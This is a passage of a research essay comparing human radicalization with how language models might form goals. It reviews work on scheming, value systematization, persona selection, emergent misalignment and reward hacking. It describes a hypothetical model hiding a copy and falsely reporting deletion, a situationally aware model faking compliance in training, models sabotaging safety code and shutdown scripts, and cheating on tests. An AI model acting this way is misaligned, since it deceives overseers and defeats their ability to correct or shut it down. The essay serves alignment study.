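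The internet has made it easier to find a doctrine before meeting its followers. Klausen judged that 17 of the 80 offenders who began to radicalize before 2010 had started online, compared with 26 of the 55 who began later. Seventeen of those 26 were converts to Islam. Most soon recruited friends or relatives, or went to meet someone they had found online. In ten cases the person they contacted was an undercover agent. The four fastest offenders, who took six months or less, had all radicalized with a friend, cousin or partner.

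Later British evidence suggests that some people do stay more isolated. *Online radicalization* (2023), by Jonathan Kenyon, Jens Binder and Christopher Baker-Beall, used professional assessments of more than 200 people convicted of extremist offences in England and Wales. Those who had radicalized mainly online became more common over time and were the least likely to have offline social connections with other extremists. The assessments draw on interviews as well as case files, so they may capture more about beliefs than court records do, but the interviews took place after conviction.

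People who radicalize online can still have ties to other extremists. Emerson Begolly, a young man in Pennsylvania, never met another jihadist in person, but he helped run an al-Qaeda forum and knew several later offenders through it. He lived with his mother, and his father was reportedly a right-wing extremist. Before he took up jihadism, Begolly had shown an interest in the far right and posed in a Nazi uniform. His attraction to extremism evidently came before his interest in jihadism, as Roy would expect, and no friend in the jihadist movement led him to either.

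## Why a language model's habits might come before a unifying goal

Begolly was drawn to extremism before he settled on jihadism. Some AI safety researchers have described a loosely similar path for a language model, which would first acquire many separate habits and later a single goal that ties them together. Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, explains in detail how this could happen. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a similar change but doubts that human examples are much of a guide to AI.

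An analogy between language models and converts needs four premises: that training rewards behaviour, so separate habits form first; that a capable model comes to explain its habits or settle conflicts between them; that a compact goal which fits the habits is then favoured; and that this goal guides the model in new cases. This argument is a reconstruction. Most of its parts come from Ngo and Carlsmith, but neither compares the change to religious conversion. Any one of the premises could be false even if the others were true.

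### Training rewards behaviour, so separate habits form first

Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever internal processes produced high-scoring behaviour, whether or not a goal was among them. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, build on this in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They expect a model to end up with motivations that cause the behaviour training selects for. A habit of apologizing after mistakes could therefore survive training with no goal behind it.

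A goal could also produce the behaviour that training rewards. A model whose goal was to get high scores for their own sake, or one with some unrelated long-term aim, might behave just as well in training as a model with a bundle of good habits. So rewarding behaviour in training doesn't show that habits come first.

A better reason is that training works through small adjustments, each of which has to improve the model's score. Carlsmith uses this to question whether training could turn a harmless model into a schemer, since making its goals slightly more long-term might not improve its score. The same reasoning suggests that habits come early, although he does not draw that conclusion. A habit such as apologizing can improve the score immediately, but a long-term goal helps only if the model can already work out how to pursue it.

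Habits may also last. Carlsmith describes a bond trader whose rules of thumb work better than reasoning explicitly about every trade, even though they would fail in another market. A model that meets a limited range of tasks may likewise never need more than habits.

Ngo expects early training to give advanced AI systems values, meaning things they treat as desirable in themselves, such as obedience, curiosity or appearing trustworthy. A habit need not involve any such value, so his account applies only to a later stage, when a model already has values.

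### A capable model explains its habits or settles conflicts between them

Trained habits can conflict, for instance when a user wants a short answer to a question that can't be answered honestly in a few words. Ngo defines value systematization as the process by which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. In his clearest human example, utilitarianism, someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly about total welfare, which they can then use to decide between conflicting intuitions.

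A commenter on Ngo's post asked why an agent that cares about three things would rewrite itself to care about a fourth instead. The commenter argued that the fourth might be a useful summary, but the agent would keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replied that the original values often give no definite answer in hard cases, and that a highly capable mind will probably find and correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

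But a model could settle conflicts without forming a goal, by following whichever habit is stronger at the moment or by learning an exception for each kind of conflict. Another commenter compared this to chess, where players' rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions as they improve. Carlsmith points out that some people make little effort to put their values in order and still do other difficult things well. Ngo himself says that people rarely systematize their taste in food, and he thinks AI systems may systematize their values much less than people do.

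People also differ in how much they feel they need reasons. *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, a comment on Ngo's post, quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues that traditional cultures simply follow their customs and that fundamentalists later supply the missing "becauses". If he is right, whole communities can have a practice before a doctrine to justify it. The comment also quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people why certain disgusting but harmless acts were wrong. Students at the University of Pennsylvania gave reasons readily, while working-class adults a few blocks away often stared at him in disbelief. A language model is probably more like the students, because users constantly ask it for reasons and developers train it to give good ones.

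Cushman argued that people often adopt the reasons they make up for their habits, but a language model need not. When it explains an answer, the explanation can influence the rest of that conversation but doesn't change the model's weights. Unless the system stores notes, the explanation doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

A person may come to believe a reason just by repeating it, but a model's explanation has a lasting effect on the model only if developers later include it in training or reward it. For example, Ngo suggests that if developers rewarded a model for accurately describing its intentions before each task, it might come to favour intentions that it could describe and justify quickly.

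### A compact goal that fits the habits is then favoured

Ngo compares values to scientific theories. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, which explained more with fewer assumptions. He expects something similar to happen to a model's values, because neural networks tend towards simple solutions that also work on new examples. He also describes an opposing pressure, which he calls conservatism, to preserve the model's existing values. This pressure arises partly because training changes a network only gradually.

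Carlsmith makes simplicity more concrete by counting the parameters, or internal numbers, that a network uses for a given job. Using fewer leaves more for other work. Suppose, with invented figures, that each habit takes up 20 units of a network's capacity, a goal takes up 10, and the machinery for planning towards goals takes up 100. Three habits then take up 60 units, less than the 110 for a goal and its machinery, but ten habits take up 200. If the model already has the planning machinery because other tasks require it, the goal adds only 10 units, which is less than a single habit.

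On these figures, the pressure towards a goal grows as a model becomes more capable. But working out every act from a goal takes time. Ngo answers that a model can store its conclusions and follow them by default, as utilitarians do in everyday life. However, the stored conclusions would be much like the old habits and would take up much of the capacity the goal was supposed to save. Carlsmith guesses that, for a schemer, the burden of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

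Training can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. He imagines a model that values acquiring resources and is then trained in settings where money is the only resource. It may end up valuing only money. Ngo acknowledges that his whole account is very speculative.

### That goal guides behaviour in new cases

A hypothetical example shows what a goal could add to a model's habits. A company trains a model to manage its computer files, and the model learns three habits from 1,000 training tasks. It asks for any file or tool it lacks, saves copies of its work, and promptly reports its own mistakes. Two quite different goals would be consistent with all three habits.

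| Trained habit | If the goal is to do what users want | If the goal is to keep and extend its own access |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for missing files and tools | It can finish the job | It gains access |
| Saves copies of its work | Users lose nothing in a crash | It can carry on after an interruption |
| Reports its own mistakes | Users can correct them | Users trust it with more |

The company then cancels the project and tells the model to delete every copy and give up its passwords. A model that wants to do what users want will comply, but one that wants to keep its access may hide a copy and say that it has deleted everything. Both models would have earned full marks on all 1,000 training tasks.

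The example follows one of Ngo's, in which a model that values curiosity, tools and stockpiling resources systematizes these values into the goal of gaining power over the world. In one of his benign examples, a model that values obedience and human morality might come to want whatever a person would have wanted in ideal circumstances.

A model with no goal might also keep a copy, because it always saves copies. But it would probably report this when someone pointed out the mistake, since that is one of its habits too. A single act of disobedience is therefore weak evidence of a goal, and consistent concealment would be stronger evidence. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's post, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes afterwards, depending on what motivated it. It also acknowledges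 that their model leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI's motivations, which Ngo tries to explain.

Even if a model acquires a real goal, it may have to pursue that goal through old habits that sometimes get in the way. Carlsmith imagines a person with a similar problem, a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. His plan requires him to work efficiently, but he handles the animals too gently and his distress distracts him.

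### Why the order matters for scheming

If the file-managing model had had the goal of keeping access from the start, training could have weakened that goal on any of the 1,000 tasks where it led to a bad result. If the goal forms only after the last task, training has never rewarded or penalized it. The developers rewarded the model for saving copies, but never for keeping one against instructions. The model could then have this goal despite a perfect record, which it earned through its habits.

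Habits alone would not make the model a schemer, because Carlsmith says a schemer must be ready to stop behaving well once that no longer serves its plan. He also thinks the timing of the goal matters because of what he calls situational awareness, a model's understanding that it is in training and how training works.

If the file manager acquires its goal before it has this awareness, the developers can add ten tasks in which users ask it to delete everything. It will keep copies and get low scores, and training will tend to remove the goal. If it acquires the goal afterwards, it may realize that the developers would change it if it kept a copy. It then deletes everything in all ten tasks and again scores the same as a model whose goal is to do what users want.

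Carlsmith sees several obstacles to removing a bad goal early. Developers may not think of the right tests, and may not know when awareness begins. A model trained on a lot of text about AI may be close to awareness before fine-tuning starts.

Ngo adds that the model's behaviour hardly needs to change when its values do. It can keep helping people as a means to something else. Its values might also not change until it meets a new situation, as a politician might think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. He thinks value concretization could counteract this, because training may discard an aim that seldom affects what the model does. That protection is strongest for goals that form during training.

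Carlsmith's discussion of how many goals could lead to scheming also depends on when a goal forms. In his illustration, 2¹⁰⁰ goals would give a model a reason to scheme for every one that would not. If each training step could halve the number of goals still possible, 100 steps would be enough to offset this ratio, which might otherwise make scheming seem likely. A very large training run may have more than a million steps. These steps can't rule out a goal that forms after training has ended.

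The order in which habits and goals form would matter much less if training reached the same final model by any route. Carlsmith cites research by Chris Mingard and colleagues suggesting that, at least in some settings, training resembles drawing networks at random until one performs well enough. If so, early habits would have no special influence on the result. Carlsmith guesses that the route does matter, and he thinks scheming is more likely if it does. In 2023 he put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed, situationally aware model somewhat better than human level, trained by standard methods. That estimate covers every way scheming might arise, including those where the goal does not grow out of habits.

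A model might even start scheming for power before it had settled on the goal that would later justify doing so. Carlsmith notes that people often seek power without knowing what they want it for. He imagines an AI that avoids modification because it will probably do better with more options, whatever it turns out to value.

### A model that has already read every doctrine

In the four-premise argument, the unifying goal is new, but a language model has been trained on text about a vast range of goals before fine-tuning begins. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, builds a rival account on this fact. In that account, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds think and behave in order to predict text well. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant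 that users meet.

On this account, the model learns from each training example what sort of character would respond that way. This is much like Bem's self-perception, except that the model infers the traits of a character it is portraying. A few examples could bring in a whole set of traits and aims together, so the model need not go through a long period of having only separate habits. Marks and colleagues argue that training would tend to reuse characters the model can already portray because this is simpler than building a new agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals.

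Unlike the four-premise argument, this account can give a reason to expect the file manager to have the harmless goal. Suppose the text the model has read contains 99 conscientious employees for every character who wants to keep its own access, and both kinds would show the three trained habits. Training on those habits would leave the odds at 99 to 1, so the model would very probably delete the copies.

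Even so, the model might adopt a goal that training never rewarded. Developers tell it that it is an AI, and it has read many stories about AIs that turn on people. Marks and colleagues report that AI assistants have sometimes claimed to want to make paperclips, a standard goal in such stories, and think it extremely implausible that fine-tuning encouraged this. In this case, the doctrine existed first, in other people's writing. Marks and colleagues add that information about earlier chatbots seems to influence how later ones behave, so an explanation one model invents for its habits might become part of another's character.

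A person can know a doctrine without holding it, as a historian can know the Nichiren Shoshu teachings thoroughly without ever chanting. Similarly, the same model can write a convincing speech for a pacifist and for a general, so its reading gives it possible goals without committing it to any of them. For a model, reading may therefore come first, then practice, and then commitment to one of the doctrines it has read.

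Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains AI behaviour. Neural networks have learned chess and Go from scratch by reinforcement learning, with no human characters to copy, so goal-directed behaviour can arise in other ways. Those other ways could become more important with much more reinforcement learning, although Marks and colleagues have the impression that their account predicted behaviour no worse in 2025, when developers greatly expanded such training. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises a further difficulty, which is that most existing methods for studying a model's character describe its behaviour without distinguishing between the motives that could explain it.

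Persona selection seems the better explanation for an assistant that mostly talks with people, since its fine-tuning resembles conversations in its pretraining data. The argument from habits is stronger for a model that spends a long time learning tasks unlike anything people have written about. Both processes could also occur if fine-tuning selected a thoughtful character, which then tried to organize its values.

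### Practice without friends

The evidence from people is strongest for group ties, which a language model lacks. Only the finding about practice could apply to a model, and even in people, practice may work mainly by keeping a recruit among believers, as evidence from the lottery for pilgrims to Mecca suggested. A model can learn from what people write, but it has no need to please a friend or justify having joined a group.

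Unlike Balch's spiritual seekers, a model also cannot choose its practice. Developers decide what it practises, whatever its earlier inclinations. In people, practice and belief go together partly because those already inclined to believe take up the practice, and developers' control removes that reason. It also removes a possible cause of belief, because a convert who freely took up chanting may come to believe in order to explain that choice, while a model that had no say in its training has less to explain.

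Developers can save copies of a model throughout its training, and researchers can test each copy on the same new case, which they cannot do with a human convert.

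## What experiments on language models show about behaviour and stated goals

Most experiments only compare a model before and after training, but a few have used checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, to find out what changes first. Together, these experiments bear on four questions. Does training a model on behaviour alone change how it describes itself? Does the model then give reasons for that behaviour? Does the reason attached to an act affect what the model learns from it? Does one stable goal come to govern what the model does in new situations? The argument that a unifying goal could grow out of habits depends on a yes to the last question, even if the answers to the other three are yes.

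### Describing a trained habit

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of decisions, such as choosing a gamble over a safe payment, without any text describing the tendency behind them. They then asked one model how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

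An experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which the same paper describes, makes it less plausible that such a model simply became more likely to produce any word connected with risk. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make decisions using randomly generated weights. For example, a model choosing between flats might have to count rent twice as heavily as distance from work. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Nobody could guess random weights from general knowledge about people or AI, so the models must have drawn on something they had learned in training.

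*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model can produce such a report. A rank-1 adapter, about the smallest add-on that researchers can train while leaving the rest of the model fixed, was enough. The effect was specific to the kind of task in the training examples. This looks more like a separate label for each habit than a general view of itself that the model could use to unify them.

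In these experiments the researchers trained only the behaviour, so the models' new description of themselves must have come from the new behaviour or from whatever produced it. But because the researchers questioned the models after training, the experiments cannot show whether the description changed later than the behaviour. "Risk-seeking" also names a habit without identifying an aim that the habit serves.

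### From unsafe code to a harmful self-image

Training a language model on one bad habit can also change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then sometimes answered unrelated questions by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against what its developers and users want, and they call this spread from a narrow habit emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6 per cent were on 48 questions chosen in advance.

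Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such models also describe themselves as harmful. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then retrained each model on correct answers or secure code. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged across the three sizes. The average scores were all below 0.1 before this training.

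| Measure | After wrong trivia | After retraining on correct trivia | After insecure code | After retraining on secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful intentions stated | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Harmfulness by self-rating | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose when the answers became harmful and fell when the answers improved. But retraining on correct trivia brought the stated intentions almost back to zero, while the answers stayed more than half as harmful as before. Part of this gap may come from the harmfulness measure, which counts only the worst of ten answers to each question. The gap still suggests that a model can describe itself as reformed when its behaviour has only partly improved. Vaugrante and colleagues tested each model at only three stages, so they could not tell whether harmful answers or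 harmful self-descriptions came first.

Whether a model's description of itself matches its behaviour also depends on the training data. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each fine-tuned model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports picked the misaligned description in 96 to 100 per cent of trials, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice picked the aligned one every time. Yet when each test question was put to them ten times, the model trained on bad security advice gave at least one harmful answer to 97 per cent of the questions, and the one trained on bad legal advice did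 so for 92 per cent.

Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial model chose its own harmful answers 99 per cent of the time, while the insecure-code model did so only 14 per cent of the time.

The form of the question also matters. On a self-assessment scale like the one Vaugrante and colleagues used, the three models whose answers had described them as aligned still moved from 0.04 to between 0.28 and 0.41, so the same model seemed somewhat misaligned on one test and perfectly aligned on another. A preliminary look inside the networks suggested that harmful behaviour and self-assessment depend on nearly independent patterns of activity, which would be surprising if a single malicious goal produced both.

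### Whether a self-description is about the model

A model could describe itself quite well using only a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar checked for this in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) with 12 models and nine tests of behaviour, including whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They asked each model how often it would show each behaviour in various conditions, and correlated its predictions with what it did. A correlation of 1 would mean the model perfectly predicted which conditions produced more of the behaviour, and 0 would mean its predictions had no such relationship to what it did.

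When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with its answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and more strongly still with other models' answers about themselves (0.35). The models also predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general.

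These results are compatible with Plunkett's, because he and his colleagues gave each model an arbitrary new habit, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies that many assistants share. A model may be able to report something that fine-tuning has just added without having any special knowledge of the rest of its behaviour. In that case, an ordinary model's account of its own goals would be weak evidence that it has them.

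Blandfort and Pawar then trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some of the models' predictions about themselves but also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before the training.

A model's description of itself can even come before the behaviour. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music. Researchers collected its statements about itself and fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on them. The resulting model behaved in misaligned ways slightly more often than the model that made the statements. The increase appeared when it carried out tasks, and much less when it talked. Fine-tuning on statements from the ordinary GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

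Here the model first learned to describe itself in a certain way and its conduct followed, which is the reverse of the order in Balch's UFO group. However, the content of the statements may not have caused the conduct. Other experiments have found that a model can pick up traits from the output of a closely related model even when that output doesn't mention them.

### Reasons for a trained choice

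In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what a model writes when its training and instructions conflict. They used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, which they taught to write out its reasoning before answering. In one setting, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for recommending the safe option, the risky option, the sooner of two payments, or the later one.

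In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and the researchers trained it towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest-scoring one. They then tested it on new prompts with a "constitution", a set of principles opposed to the behaviour they had rewarded. For instance, a model trained to prefer immediate payments had to follow principles in favour of waiting.

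As training went on, the models followed these principles less and produced more strenuous arguments that they were following them. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated, meaning it worked towards a conclusion already fixed). Motivated reasoning increased in all five settings. In one case the model reasoned that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry and so leading them to oppose racism.

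The two models that had learned opposite attitudes to risk are the most informative. They started out identical, yet each gave reasons for the option its own training had rewarded, despite principles that favoured the other option. The quality of the arguments can hardly explain both choices. This is good evidence of rationalization, even though each model wrote its reasons before its answer, because the trained tendency existed before both.

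The experiment's design may exaggerate the result. In the four choice settings, Howe and Carroll asked the model for what it thought was the right answer before it went through the principles, which encourages it to defend that answer. When they told it to follow the principles directly, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. Gemini also had access to what the principles required when it rated the reasoning, so it may have marked some reasoning as motivated merely because it supported the forbidden option. One of the researchers rated 50 of the examples, and those ratings matched Gemini's exactly on 27 and were within one point on 46.

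There is also a simpler explanation for some of the reasoning. The answers that Howe and Carroll rewarded included the reasoning behind each choice, so training may have strengthened the arguments along with the choices. The model could then have repeated those arguments when the new principles conflicted with the choices it had been trained to make.

Across the ten rounds, disobedience and motivated reasoning grew together, with no clear sign that either came first. The researchers did not test whether the model went on to use its invented reasons elsewhere, as a person who says he chants to bring about world peace might later join a peace march for the same reason.

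In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code, whether it had goals its developers had not intended. One answer was that it wanted as much power as possible. Another was that it wanted to "make the world a better place", which sometimes meant breaking rules. The stated goal thus varied between answers, and Graham and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier harmlessness training was still active and made the new bad behaviour sound well-meant.

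### When the same act has a different meaning

The reason given for an act can change what a model learns from it. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code produced hardly any misalignment outside coding when Betley and colleagues presented the code as teaching material for a security course.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a related effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests can fail. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks and then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic. Its scores on tests of other misbehaviour worsened at about the point when it learned to cheat. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to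 sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

They then repeated the training with a prompt that told the model cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in almost every case, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The cheating was the same in both versions, so cheating alone cannot explain the broader change.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and odd tastes in art and music. When they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for testing, the models kept the narrow habits they were trained on but showed much less misalignment elsewhere. With the insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors also reduced misalignment, but a placebo prompt with nearly the same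 wording and no mention of errors did not.

In another experiment, researchers first taught a small model that an assistant named Alice writes in capital letters and one named Bob writes in Spanish. In later training, a prompt that relied on one of these associations could suppress the matching trait only if the model had already learned that association. The prompt's wording was the same either way, so the effect depended on what the model had learned to associate with the words.

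Tan and colleagues think that such a prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less need to change the model as a whole. The logic resembles that of the marcher who learns nothing about her values if outside pressure would have made anyone march, though they do not draw the comparison with self-perception in people. Suppose that 2 per cent of the characters a model can portray are malicious, and that 90 per cent of those, but only 10 per cent of the others, would write insecure code without being asked. One such piece of code raises the probability that the assistant is malicious from 2 per cent to about 16 per cent. If the user has asked for insecure code and both kinds of character would supply it, the probability stays at 2 per cent.

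The comparison fits a prompt that permits cheating better than one that calls the assistant evil. The second kind assigns the model a character rather than applying outside pressure, and the model may learn to play that character only when told to. Tan and colleagues found that after such training, a prompt they had not used in training, "You write insecure code", could still bring out broad misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites similar results from Dubiński and colleagues, whose models passed general tests but remained misaligned on prompts resembling their training data. Training with such prompts therefore, at least sometimes, limits where a trait appears without removing it.

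A model's existing beliefs may also affect what an act means. *Knowingly Wrong* argues that training a model on answers that contradict its own beliefs can cause misalignment. It builds on an earlier finding that fine-tuning a model on invalid solutions to maths problems makes it more inclined towards evil. A teacher who gives a wrong answer while knowing the right one is deceiving the class, not just being careless, and a model trained on a great deal of writing about people could generalize quite differently from the two.

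These experiments show that an interpretation can influence what a model learns while the habit is still forming. This supports the claim in the third question, but it fits persona selection better than the view that habits form first and the model interprets them later. None of the experiments shows that the interpretation amounts to a goal, though the sabotage attempts in the Anthropic study show that its effects can extend to new tasks.

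### Essays about Putin

A model can change its stated opinion after writing an essay, much as people seem to in dissonance experiments. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 50 essays praising Vladimir Putin, 50 criticizing him and 50 about a topic in statistics. After each one, they told it to set the essay aside and rate Putin from its broad knowledge. Compared with its average rating after the statistics essays, its average was about one standard deviation higher after the favourable essays and about one lower after the critical essays.

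A second study used 900 conversations. In half, the researchers ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. GPT-4o's ratings after writing favourable and critical essays differed by 3.2 standard deviations when it was given an order and 4.2 when it was offered a choice. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it could choose, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate the quality of the 600 essays about Putin. Adjusting for quality did not noticeably reduce the effect.

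Lehr and colleagues see this as something like a human drive for consistency, and possibly a rudimentary analogue of a self. Jamie Cummins and colleagues disagree in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study, but in some conversations the user supplied the essay instead of asking GPT-4o to write it. The ratings moved towards the essay's view in both cases. A model predicts its next words from everything already in the conversation, so praise of Putin can make more praise likely, whoever wrote it.

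This is a strong objection to the first study. It applies less to the second, which varied whether the model had a choice, because Cummins and colleagues instead varied who wrote the essay. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they have new data against the critics' evidence and that they never claimed GPT-4o was sentient.

GPT-4o could have shown the effect of choice without having a self. The two prompts were worded differently, and small differences in wording can change a model's answers considerably. GPT-4o was also presumably trained on many accounts of the classic dissonance experiments, and it may have reproduced the textbook result. That would explain why it showed the effect so clearly when 39 laboratories could not find it in students.

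In either case, the change is in stated attitude, and the researchers arranged for the essay to come first. The new attitude also lasts only as long as the conversation. Nobody tested whether GPT-4o would later act on the more favourable view of Putin it had stated.

### Whether one goal governs what a model does

If a model had one stable goal, separate conversations should usually reveal the same goal, unless the model was hiding it. Graham and colleagues tested models' consistency by asking each of 175 questions 20 times, in separate conversations. They chose clear questions with high stakes or an obvious good answer, so that ambiguity or indifference could not easily explain a contradiction. One question was what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the 20 answers so that no single speaker could sincerely hold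 answers from different groups.

They measured the spread of answers by their entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all 20 answers agree, H is zero. If they split evenly between two incompatible positions, H is about 0.69, and e to the power of H gives 2, the effective number of positions.

Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic had an average score of 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, the fine-tuned model gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave one.

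Another version had learned individually harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier researchers had reported that it took on Hitler's persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who it was. It had apparently learned to bring up Hitler, but not to apply the name specifically to itself.

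Some of this confusion may be damage from the training. The insecure-code model solved 78 per cent of a set of school maths problems and the reward-hacking model 74 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the original. But several other fine-tuned models matched the original at maths and still contradicted themselves more often. Adding written reasoning to the training examples helped only partly.

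For two politically slanted models, mixing an equal number of ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency to its original level. Developers normally train on much more varied data than these experiments used, so narrow fine-tuning is probably a poor test of whether a goal can form in ordinary training. The contradictions are evidence against a stable goal in the models Graham and colleagues tested, but much weaker evidence against one in other models.

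The ordinary models' consistency does not show that they have a unifying goal either. Developers have trained them on many questions of this kind, so a collection of well-trained habits could produce the same score. A model that always declines to answer would also count as perfectly consistent.

Behaviour that looks purposeful can have other causes too. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. Some of the models often sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could keep working. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that this resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. The models seem to have been resolving two conflicting instructions rather than pursuing a goal of self-preservation.

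### What changes first during training

Schreiber and Goldstein come closest to observing a narrow habit become a broader disposition. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They trained each model twice, saving checkpoints every few steps, and had the models complete sentences unrelated to programming. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

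Only two of the 12 models became broadly misaligned in both runs, and another three in one. In the seven runs where it happened, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding habit by the last checkpoint before the broader change became statistically detectable. In the least clear-cut run, the figure was 75 per cent. The habit came before the wider disposition, as the argument from habits predicts. But that disposition consisted of violent or deceptive completions, and Schreiber and Goldstein did not test whether a single aim produced them.

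A change can also begin before a test can detect it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the first step of fine-tuning is already linked to broad misalignment, and that the link depends on how harmful the intent behind the training examples seems. The researchers traced this to a pattern of internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning. When they blocked the pattern throughout training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. When they added it to a model they had not fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4 per cent.

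If they are right, the broad trait was already available in the model, as persona selection would predict, rather than growing out of the coding habit. Training on insecure code strengthened the trait until it showed up in unrelated answers. Schreiber and Goldstein's order would then be the order in which the two changes became visible.

Both findings may depend on details of the training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was brittle, and that one apparent change in how models responded to repeated retraining was largely due to the length of the responses in the data. The models' internal representations also drifted back and forth whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and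 13 datasets, found no clear relationship with size. It includes only one run of each combination, so chance differences between runs may have hidden a relationship.

There is less evidence from reinforcement learning, although goals seem most likely to form in this kind of training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) gave public checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 the same 76 tasks and counted the answers in which the model sought things such as resources or its own survival. Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different goals would lead an AI to seek these same things.

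After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, this behaviour appeared in 22 tasks where it had not appeared before. The rate then fell to 22 per cent at step 800, 17 per cent at step 1,375 and 12 per cent in the final release, below its level before reinforcement learning began. More training therefore did not steadily make OLMo-3 look more goal-directed. However, the 12 per cent figure represents only nine tasks, and the study followed a single model.

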